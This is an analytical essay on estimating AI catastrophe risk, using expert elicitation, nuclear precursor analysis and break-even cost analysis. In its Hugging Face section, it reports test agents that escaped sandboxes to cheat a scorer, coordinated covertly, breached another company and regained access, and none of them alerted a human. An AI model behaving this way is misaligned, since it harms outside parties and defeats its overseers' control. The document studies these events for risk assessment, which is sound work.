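Experts may find it easier to estimate the parts of a catastrophe than the whole. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends breaking each route to harm into steps that researchers can measure. A step that is very hard for attackers without AI is a bottleneck, and a model that helps with it deserves more attention than one that helps with an easy step. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses expert judgement when estimating reactor risks.

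*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the idea to criminals and other attackers who use AI. The researchers choose representative attacks and divide each into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They first use past attacks and intelligence about current ones to estimate the risk with little or no AI. They enter these figures in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Then they estimate how much AI changes each figure, using evidence such as benchmark scores, and combine the results into a total.

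The estimates of AI's effect came from nine cybersecurity experts in a Delphi study and from language models. One expert checked the language models' figures for implausible values. Using language models makes it practical to fill in a large risk model, but their estimates add no new observations of attacks, and one reviewer may miss errors that look reasonable.

The same approach can be tried on misalignment. All the probabilities in this example are invented, and each assumes that the previous steps have happened:

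| Step within ten years | Estimate | Half | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer deploys a model able to defeat human oversight | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| The model has seriously unintended aims | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Monitors fail to notice before it acts on them | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| It causes a catastrophe before anyone stops it | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| **All four** | **1 in 500** | **1 in 8,000** | **about 1 in 31** |

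If all four estimates are wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. The highest total is 256 times the lowest, although each estimate looks reasonable by itself. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the exponent becomes the square root of the number of steps. The typical error is then a factor of 2^√4, or four, so the total would usually lie between about one in 2,000 and one in 125.

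Which of these applies depends partly on who makes the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the cyber study, uses the same experts for every parameter in a model because each estimate helps them with the next. This should make their answers more consistent, but it also makes an optimistic expert more likely to be optimistic about every parameter.

It is easy to forget that the estimate for each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. If monitors miss only one ordinary fault in 50, an analyst who used that figure for the third step would get a total probability of one in 5,000. But the record on ordinary faults is a poor guide here, because by the third step the model can defeat oversight and has a reason to hide.

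The total also covers only one route to catastrophe. In the companion method, experts give a confidence interval with each estimate, but the interval describes their uncertainty within the model, not the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the four steps leave out the main danger, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0068, and nearly three quarters of it comes from that one-in-ten case. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thinks the chance that the model is wrong often dominates estimates of improbable disasters.

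A stepwise model is still useful for deciding what to study. If researchers showed that monitors would miss a hidden aim only one time in 50, even in a model that was trying to deceive them, the total would fall to a tenth of its current value. Better evidence on the first step could at most double the total, because that step's probability is 0.5 and can't exceed 1. Yet the first step concerns capability, which benchmarks measure best. A team that refined that figure because it had the data would be choosing its work by what is easy to measure, even with a model that lists every step.

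Cyber misuse suits this method better than misalignment does. Attackers broke into computers long before they had AI, so attacks without AI provide a baseline, and investigators can compare the steps in the model with those in real attacks. A misalignment catastrophe has no such baseline, and specialists disagree on what the steps would be.

### When expert estimates correct the bias

Asking experts corrects measurability bias when it adds a risk to a comparison that would otherwise omit it for lack of recorded cases. The Delphi panel rated misalignment on the same scale as fraud and discrimination, and gave it about 17 percent. Even if the panel exaggerated tenfold, the figure would be nearly 2 percent, which is still enough to justify asking what a company is doing about misalignment. The experts' written reasons also help, because readers can check them for bad arguments, which is hard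 to do with a bare number.

When people treat an expert estimate as an observed rate, they mistake a guess for a measurement. Saeri and colleagues state in a footnote that their percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. But a headline on the study's public website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of 24 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The sentence beneath it includes the words "experts judged", but headlines reach more people than the text below them.

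The study also compares its results with official limits on acceptable risk, such as American guidelines on dam safety, and concludes that many frameworks would treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Engineers who apply the dam guidelines can inspect the dam and consult records of floods and other dam failures. The panel had neither kind of evidence for misalignment. If its members had written only that a catastrophe was "a serious possibility", few regulators would have thought the risk exceeded a numerical limit, although the evidence would have been the same.

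## Near misses as data on accidents that have not happened

Nuclear regulators also have few past cases to study, because serious reactor accidents are very rare. They partly make up for this by studying precursors, which are events that include some of the steps that lead to a catastrophe but stop short of it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), work on the programme began shortly after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The first major report came out in 1982 and covered events from 1969 to 1979.

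### How the NRC scores an event

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it still needs cooling. The core suffers serious damage only if the normal cooling and its backups fail. NRC staff read the reports that plants file about equipment failures and other events. They match the reported failures to accident sequences in a risk model and calculate the probability that the rest of a sequence would have followed (NRC, 1999).

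Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the power grid while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The other generator has a 2 percent chance of failing. If it fails, there is a 10 percent chance that operators won't restore power before the fuel overheats. The event's score, which the NRC calls the conditional core damage probability, is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, or one in 500. If both generators had been in working order and their failures were independent, the score would have been 0.02² × 0.1 = 0.00004, or one in 25,000.

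It uses a second measure, the increase in core damage probability, when a safeguard was out of order but no event required it. Suppose the generator was broken for 90 days, and the plant had a 1 percent chance of losing grid power during that time. The fault raised the probability of core damage from 0.01 × 0.00004 to 0.01 × 0.002, an increase of about 0.00002, or one in 50,000.

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. (Some plants have a higher precursor threshold for events that challenge the plant directly.) The broken generator in the example would score twenty times the lower threshold, even though the power never went out. Several of the precursors on the NRC's list for 2024 involved emergency generators that had been out of order for three months or more.

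These probabilities are invented, but engineers at a real plant can measure many of the actual values. They test the generators regularly, so they have frequency data on the parts of an accident even though they have almost none on complete accidents.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

On 16 February 2002 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down to refuel and inspect the nozzles in the lid of its reactor vessel. Workers found cracks in some nozzles, and one came loose during repairs. Leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure inside.

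If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and two of the systems for replacing it might have failed. Debris could have clogged the sump that collects water for reuse, and the high-pressure pumps had design problems. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) scored the combined problems at 6 × 10⁻³, or six in 1,000. The NRC (2004) had described its preliminary result as the chance of core damage in the year before the discovery. A later NRC annual report counted 138 precursors in a decade, and Davis-Besse was still the most recent significant one.

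A photograph from the refuelling in 2000 already showed rust and boric acid on the reactor lid. Nobody could score the cavity until workers found it two years later, so the precursor programme would have underestimated the risk while the hole was growing. Precursor analysis can compensate for a lack of accidents, but it still depends on inspections to find the near misses.

### From scores to a rate

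Analysts can add the scores to estimate how many accidents they should have expected. An event with a one-in-500 chance of core damage counts as one five-hundredth of an accident, and the rate is

rate = sum of scores ÷ years of reactor operation.

Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years, which makes 1,000 reactor-years:

| Event | Number | Score of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid lost, one generator broken | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
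| Grid lost, both generators working | 20 | 0.00004 | 0.0008 |
| Generator broken for 90 days, grid never lost | 10 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| **All events** | **31** | | **0.003** |

The estimated rate is 0.003 ÷ 1,000, or about one accident in 333,000 reactor-years. A record of 1,000 accident-free years would by itself only rule out rates above about one in 333. The thousandfold difference comes from what engineers know about generators and operators, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that knowledge. If there were a one-in-500 chance of a single cause disabling both generators, the score in the second row would be six times as high. The 2011 tsunami at Fukushima was such a cause, flooding most of the plant's generators at once.

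The scores vary widely. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, the NRC evaluated 63,005 events and conditions from 1969 to 2005, and 262 passed the threshold of one in a million. Of these, 26 scored above one in 1,000, five above one in 100 and three above one in ten. One of those three was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

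In the full breakdown, the scores add up to between 0.36 and 3.6 accidents. The actual number was one, at Three Mile Island. The three highest-scoring events provide about 84 percent of the total, whether we place every event at the bottom of its range or at the top, so the total depends mostly on how analysts score a handful of the worst events. A regulator who only counted precursors would therefore learn little about the risk, much as BP learned little from counting injuries.

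### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, closed environments intended to keep them off the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but on 8 July an agent stuck on its task left a request for help where others could find it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran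 on an internal research model, and the rest on the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

The apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Agents had to obtain a hidden piece of text by using a particular flaw in a program, and some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

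Within hours the agents had found a way to work out the hidden text without doing the task. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 mentioned the scorer or its code as a reason. A language model did this classification, and Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check it carefully. The scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

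Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, but few refrained from it. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it." Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did so.

Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the breach three days later. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

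### How much of the sequence took place

There is no standard sequence for loss of control, but most accounts include something like these steps:

| Step | Present in July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents pursue an aim nobody authorised | Yes, cheating in the test |
| They leave a restricted environment | Yes |
| They cooperate through forbidden channels | Yes, on a large scale |
| They take over important systems | Partly: some of Hugging Face's servers and an OpenAI research cluster |
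| They hide from people | Hardly: they mainly tried to fool automated checks |
| They keep a secret copy running beyond their developer's reach | Apparently not |
| They prevent people from stopping them | No, though they regained access after OpenAI had closed earlier routes |
| They cause catastrophic harm | No |

The missing steps would have made the breach hard to reverse. The agents' aim was also narrow. One agent that had coordinated much of the cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the attack revealed no connection to the test. An agent with a lasting aim of its own would have had a reason to stay in Hugging Face's systems.

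A precursor analyst would also ask why the sequence stopped. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably ended them. If so, the stop was luck, and an analyst should not credit OpenAI with a safeguard. Hugging Face's lockout was a real safeguard, but activity had already fallen a long way by then.

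The breach itself had precursors. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces the first message board to May, when agents in training left notes for one another. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and a team at OpenAI noticed around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an evaluation in which agents were using a message board and probing the network, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes these events among several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

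The NRC's method would have been most useful here, even without numbers. An analyst who reviewed the June alert would have asked which barriers remained between the agents and other companies' computers. Agents had got past the barrier to the internet a month earlier. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system after it failed in early July, but its leaders didn't yet understand the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

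### Can anyone give the breach a score?

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot", but its technical report also describes an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face. In a test it built after the breach, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

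These claims suggest that a similar breach is much less likely where the safeguards are on. They don't lower the score of the breach that happened, because precursor analysis counts only safeguards that were working at the time. OpenAI also tested the monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, and the outside investigators did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave a much more alarming assessment, writing in a passage quoted by Platformer that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". One participant in the forum discussion *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* understood her to expect agents to soon be able to keep a secret copy running inside an AI company, rather than to take over in the next six months.

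Her figure measures how far the agents got, whereas the NRC's scores are probabilities. Suppose the agents had completed four of eight steps. If each remaining step had an even chance of success, the score would be one in 16. If each had a one-in-100 chance, the score would be one in 100 million, too low to count as a precursor. Her figure would be halfway in both cases. To choose between the two scores, an analyst would need to know how often agents that have got this far go further, and nobody has data on that comparable to a plant's generator tests.

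### Counting misbehaviour in tests and in public

More common incidents can at least show how often the early steps occur. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate under the same conditions probably lies between about 4 and 15 percent.

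The number of runs is a better measure here than the number of actions. If the 19 actions had been spread randomly across runs, they would have affected about 18, so an agent that acts without permission once seems more likely to do so again. Likewise, an analyst should treat the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face as one event, not 700 precursors, because they shared a message board and nearly all ran on the same model.

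The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched for such behaviour in exchanges with AI systems that people had shared on X. It found nearly 700 cases from October 2025 to March 2026 of what it considered scheming or related behaviour. The monthly number rose about fivefold.

This collection includes ordinary users and tasks, which laboratory tests leave out. But like the incident databases, it doesn't give a rate. Wider use of agents and more publicity may explain part of the rise, and users can't post about behaviour they didn't notice. The collection is most useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour that testers can reproduce and measure.

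### Forecasting from the most extreme answers

A developer may also want to know about behaviour too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the most extreme results from a small sample of queries to forecast behaviour across the far larger number a model receives after release.

Researchers begin with the probability that a given query produces a particular behaviour. They can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear. For broader kinds of behaviour, they run the same query many times. Most queries have a negligible probability of producing the behaviour, but a few have a much higher one, and those few matter most when a model answers millions of queries.

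The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries the highest probability is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the tenth highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The tenth highest represents the worst query in every 100, and the highest represents the worst in every 1,000. A tenfold increase in queries has therefore reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase:

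| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (observed) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

If the developer had asked each of the 1,000 queries only once, it would almost certainly have seen no bad results. Like precursor analysis, the method uses information about how close each query came to a bad result. It is also sensitive to a few points. If the tenth-highest probability had been one in 100,000 instead, the forecast for a million queries would be about one in 110. The real method fits the line to more than two points, which makes the forecast steadier.

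Jones and colleagues were able to forecast models' behaviour across up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviour included help with making dangerous chemicals and choices that would gain a model power. They checked the forecasts against larger sets of test queries, and the results show that extrapolation can work when the new queries resemble the old ones. Real users may ask different things, so a developer would still need to compare the forecasts with what happens after release.

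The Hugging Face breach would have been very hard to forecast by extrapolating from a sample of short, separate queries. It depended on many agents running at once for days and finding one another's messages, which doesn't happen in such a sample. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task.

### No agreed sequence

The NRC can score an event because engineers agree on how a core overheats, but researchers don't agree on how people would lose control of AI. Someone else could reasonably add or remove steps in the table above, and the same incident would then look closer to a catastrophe or further from one.

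Defenders of the approach can reply that reactor models were disputed too. The review group whose report led to the programme had criticised the NRC's main study of reactor accidents for understating its uncertainty. Analysts improved their models as they compared them with real events. Work on a common scale for AI has also begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms.

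The reply justifies ranking incidents but not adding up their scores. One analyst might score the Hugging Face breach at one in 100, and another might score it at one in 100,000. Both would call it a precursor by the NRC's threshold, and both might rank it above a deleted database. But if the breach were the worst event of the year, their estimates of the annual risk could differ by a factor of nearly 1,000.

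### Systems that change, and tests that change behaviour

A reactor may run for decades with much the same design, so an event from ten years ago can still be informative. But AI companies replace their models within months. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was no longer available to the investigators or, according to OpenAI, to its own researchers.

One answer is to score the safeguards as well as the model, since a monitoring system or a sandbox may outlast several models. Developers can also put each new model into a reconstruction of an old incident, and OpenAI's test of attacks on infrastructure could be used this way. A more capable model might still find a route that the reconstruction leaves out, so a good result would show only that the old route was closed. Incidents can also carry over from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running on a different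 model regained high-level access to OpenAI's systems using material that earlier agents had left behind.

A model may behave well when it recognises a test, but the opposite happened in the Hugging Face case, where the agents attacked another company largely because they expected a scorer to judge them. Tests could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Researchers can compare the two settings, as OpenAI did when it added ChatGPT's usual instructions, but a model waiting for a better opportunity could behave well in both.

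### The lesson of the chimpanzees

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Some people concluded that she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about two things she could see. The paper argues that the ape researchers relied too much on such anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals and lacked a strong theory, and that research claiming AI systems scheme risks the same mistakes.

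In the records of the breach, agents wrote about their "collective" and described their own actions as altruistic. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Precursor analysis doesn't require knowing an agent's intentions. When a valve fails, the NRC needs to know only that it failed and what was left to prevent an accident. Company logs can likewise confirm that agents entered Hugging Face's servers, whatever the agents wrote about it. The investigators also worked from about 1,300 transcripts, not just a few striking quotations.

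The criticism still applies to the rest of the calculation. The chance of a catastrophe was small if the agents were acting only to pass a test, since they would probably have stopped once they passed, but larger if they had a more general tendency to acquire access and help one another. To tell which was the case, researchers would need controlled experiments that varied the task, the scorer and the opportunities available, with predictions written down in advance.

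METR has asked for investigations that would help with this. The questions listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* include which safeguards were active and whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the second question and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), limited the investigators to the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators could tell readers if something important was missing.

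American nuclear plants must report events to the NRC as a condition of operating. In the LessWrong discussion of the METR and Redwood report, one reader proposed that the law should likewise force AI companies to accept independent investigations of incidents above a set severity. Without such a rule, each company decides which of its near misses outsiders may study, and it has the least reason to let them study the worst ones.

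## Break-even analysis when the probability is unknown

Nobody has the data to reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe from an AI near miss, but a regulator may be able to decide on a safeguard without that estimate. Break-even analysis uses the cost of a safeguard to find the lowest probability of harm at which it would be worth buying. The regulator then has to judge only whether the real probability is plausibly higher than that, which can be much easier than estimating it.

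### Benefits without a number

American agencies use break-even analysis because they often can't put a value on what their rules achieve. Since 1981, presidents have required most agencies to compare the costs and benefits of any rule with an economic impact of at least $100 million a year. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, examined all 106 such rules from 2010 to 2013. Agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two, and for 47 they gave no figure for the benefits. Of 30 major rules reviewed in fiscal year 2023, 11 still did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

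Analysts can enter zero for a missing figure. The economist Robert Hahn did this for dozens of the 136 regulations he studied, including a rule requiring double hulls on oil tankers. He argued that using zero gives agencies a reason to produce figures and that any other number would be arbitrary. Masur and Posner reply that an incentive is useless when agencies can't obtain the information, and that an informed guess is easier to justify than zero.

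A rule can also be harder to defend in court when some of its benefits have no dollar value. In 2011 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that limits on mercury from power plants would cost $9.6 billion. It put a dollar value on only one benefit of reducing mercury, about $5 million for avoiding harm to children whose mothers ate contaminated fish while pregnant. It described other effects of mercury, such as heart disease and memory loss, without pricing them, and it expected much larger benefits from cutting other pollutants. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the agency for failing to consider costs when it decided to regulate, and the majority contrasted billions of dollars in costs with "a few dollars" in benefits.

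Circular A-4 is the guidance on regulatory analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). If a rule's unquantified benefits are likely to be important, it advises the agency to calculate how small they could be before the rule's costs outweighed its benefits, which is better than counting them as zero. This advice is in the September 2003 version. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, a revised version applied to new proposals from 1 March 2024. OMB reinstated the 2003 version in February 2025, after an executive order (White House, 2025) required it to revoke the revision.

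A federal rule that required AI companies to spend $200 million a year on a safeguard would be large enough to need this kind of analysis. The same executive order set up a "ten-for-one" system, in which agencies identify existing regulations to eliminate when they issue a new one, so a good break-even result might not be enough to get the rule adopted.

### Body scanners at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens air passengers in the United States, used break-even analysis to justify body scanners. Metal detectors can't find nonmetallic explosives, such as the bomb a passenger tried to set off on a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. The TSA began installing scanners in 2008, and in 2011 a court ordered it to consult the public about them. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, complained that the proposed rule did not even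 include a break-even analysis, and the TSA added one to the final version.

TSA's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016) puts the cost of the scanners at $2,146 million from 2008 to 2017, or $204.57 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate. The TSA then estimated the direct loss if a bomber destroyed an airliner. It counted $9.1 million for each death and added the cost of the aircraft and the emergency response. Dividing the loss by the annual cost shows how often the scanners would have to prevent an attack to pay for themselves:

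| Aircraft | Loss | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | $4,811 million | One attack prevented every 23.5 years |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2,791 million | Every 13.6 years |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1,434 million | Every 7 years |
| Airbus A320 | $1,305 million | Every 6.4 years |
| Boeing 737-700 | $1,075 million | Every 5.25 years |

These are rates of attacks prevented. If the scanners stopped only half of the bombings that would otherwise succeed, bombers would have to be able to destroy an A380 about every 12 years without the scanners.

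The TSA left out indirect losses, such as the damage to the economy if people became afraid to fly. If an attack would cost $50 billion in total, the scanners would need to prevent only one every 244 years. But the TSA also included money it had already spent. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2016) gives the cost up to the end of 2014 as $1,439 million, about two thirds of the total. Using only the annual cost for 2015 to 2017, $235.56 million, would shorten the intervals in the table by about an eighth.

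The break-even analysis gave the TSA and its critics specific attack rates to argue over, but it did not settle whether the scanners were worth buying, because the TSA published no estimate of how often attacks would occur. The agency had prepared a classified risk analysis, *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)* (2011), which remained secret until 2024. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2013), Harper, Mueller and Stewart of the Cato Institute told the TSA that independent studies had found the scanners far from worth their cost, even if they worked.

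### The formula

Suppose that without a safeguard there is a probability *p* each year of a catastrophe that causes a loss *L*. The safeguard costs *C* a year and removes a share *r* of the risk, which lowers the probability to *p*(1 − *r*). The expected loss falls from *pL* to *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, a saving of *prL*. The safeguard is worth its cost if *prL* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is

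p* = C ÷ (L × r).

The TSA calculated *L* ÷ *C*, so its results describe *p* × *r* and leave open how effective the scanners are.

Now suppose a safeguard on AI agents costs $200 million a year and removes 10 percent of the risk of a misalignment catastrophe. For a loss of $100 billion, p* is 0.2 ÷ (100 × 0.1), or 2 percent a year. For a loss of $1 trillion, it is 0.2 percent, or one in 500. The result is just as sensitive to *r* as to *L*:

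| Share of the risk removed | p* for a $100 billion loss | p* for a $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1% | Over 100% | 20% |

A safeguard that removes only a thousandth of the risk could never pay for itself by preventing a $100 billion catastrophe, even if the catastrophe were certain.

Frequency data are still useful here. If the same safeguard also prevents the loss of $50 million worth of data a year, the reduction in catastrophic risk has to justify only the remaining $150 million, and every figure in the table falls by a quarter.

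The formula compares a year's spending with the risk in that year. A delay between the spending and the loss makes a large difference, because Circular A-4 requires agencies to discount future benefits at both 3 and 7 percent, according to OMB's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*. Suppose a single payment of $200 million today would remove 10 percent of the risk of a $1 trillion loss in 30 years. At a 7 percent discount rate, the loss has a present value of $131 billion, and the break-even probability is about 1.5 percent. At a 3 percent rate, the break-even probability is about 0.5 percent.

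### A different question

A ranking by recorded cases gives a misalignment catastrophe a score of zero. With break-even analysis, the regulator asks whether its probability plausibly exceeds p*, so the lack of an observed frequency is no longer a reason to do nothing. Someone who rejects the safeguard because a $1 trillion catastrophe is too unlikely must believe that its chance is below one in 500 a year, and the period without a catastrophe is much too short to show that. Supporters must believe the chance is higher, and they need an argument for that too.

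The Delphi panel's estimate of about 17 percent for misalignment over five years is equivalent to about 3.7 percent a year. At a loss of $100 billion, the panel's financial threshold for a catastrophe, the safeguard breaks even at 2 percent a year. It would therefore pass if the panel was right but fail if the true probability was half the panel's estimate. When a safeguard is this close to break-even, the result still depends on the disputed expert estimates.

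From 2009 to 2012, Sunstein ran the White House office that reviews agencies' analyses. His *The Limits of Quantification* (2014) suggests three ways to make the judgement less arbitrary. The simplest is to set upper and lower bounds. If even the lowest defensible estimate of a rule's benefits exceeds its cost, the agency can go ahead without a precise figure.

Agencies can also compare an unpriced benefit with something they have already priced. The Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars even though the quantified costs exceeded the quantified benefits by at least $200 million. It cited, among other things, the anguish of parents who back over their own children. At $9 million per life, the unquantified benefits would have to be worth as much as preventing about 22 deaths to make up the difference.

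When neither approach works, Sunstein wants the agency to say what information is missing and what conditions would justify the rule. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes similar guidance that would have an agency admit it can't quantify a likelihood, then summarise and evaluate the evidence.

Misalignment mostly falls into this last group, because defensible estimates of its probability lie on both sides of one in 500. Sunstein acknowledges the objection that break-even analysis without bounds may be little more than a hunch. Writing "worth buying if the annual risk exceeds one in 500 and the safeguard removes a tenth of it" is still an improvement, because engineers can then look for evidence on whether the safeguard removes that much of the risk.

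### Where the guesswork goes

Break-even analysis removes the need to guess *p*, but the regulator must still guess *L* and *r*. Nobody has measured what share of misalignment risk any safeguard removes. Developers can plant misbehaviour and count how often a monitor catches it, but a capable model's own misbehaviour might be harder to catch than the planted examples. A safeguard could even increase the risk, for instance by training models to evade it. If it has a 60 percent chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40 percent chance of adding a tenth, the average *r* is 2 percent, and *p\** is five times as high as it would be if the safeguard were certain to remove a tenth.

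A large enough assumed loss can justify any cost. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people and each death counted as $10 million, the loss would be $8,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world. A safeguard that cut this risk by 10 percent would break even at an annual probability of one in 4 million if it cost $200 million a year, and at one in 80,000 if it cost $10 billion a year. An advocate who multiplied the assumed loss by ten could justify ten times the spending without any new evidence.

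In *Breaking Bad*, a reply to Sunstein, Farber (2014) objects to using the value of a statistical life, which comes from the extra pay workers demand for slightly riskier jobs, as a benchmark for quite different harms. It seems equally unsafe to multiply that value by hundreds of millions of deaths. An agency can limit the problem by publishing p* for several sizes of loss. When it compares two safeguards against the same catastrophe, it doesn't need *L* or *p*, because the better buy is the one with the lower cost per unit of risk removed.

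Farber also doubts that officials can set sensible bounds. They are prone to groupthink and optimism, and after years without a disaster they may treat a small risk as zero. He points out that agencies failed to foresee massive blowouts at deep-water oil rigs and nuclear meltdowns caused by tsunamis. These biases would affect any method, as he partly concedes, but he worries that break-even analysis could make officials too confident in a subjective judgement.

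His strongest objection concerns unlikely but very bad possibilities. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is 5 percent. The probability is then very likely below the break-even figure of 0.2 percent, but its average is 0.59 percent, almost three times as high. The regulator should buy the safeguard, but would reject it if the only test were whether the probability was more likely than not to exceed p*.

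A break-even test can also make a choice look like a simple yes or no. Farber describes federal standards to prevent rape in prisons, which passed the test so easily that commentators asked for stricter ones. The Department of Justice refused, on grounds he considers dubious. A regulator could also make the opposite mistake and approve a stricter rule whose extra cost isn't justified. A version of the AI safeguard that cost $500 million and removed 12 percent of the risk would break even at about 0.4 percent for a $1 trillion loss. But the additional $300 million would remove only two more percentage points of the risk and would break even at 1.5 percent, so the regulator needs to test each extra step separately.

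Revesz (2014), in *Quantifying Regulatory Benefits*, welcomes break-even analysis unless it diverts effort from quantifying benefits. That diversion is a danger for AI, since a company could repeat the same calculation every year without paying for research that would improve its estimate of *r*.

Masur and Posner would go further and have agencies state their best guess of the missing figure. An agency would have to plan how to check its guess after the rule took effect, revise it as evidence arrived, and keep it consistent with other agencies' estimates. Stating a guess would expose assumptions that a break-even figure leaves unstated. This approach would work poorly for the probability of a misalignment catastrophe, because another year without one is very weak evidence. It suits *r* better, since developers can keep testing a safeguard against new models.

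### Minimax regret

Other decision rules are meant for cases that break-even analysis does not settle. Suppose a regulator believes that the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe is between one in 100,000 and one in 100, but can say no more. The same $200 million safeguard would break even at one in 500, which is inside that range.

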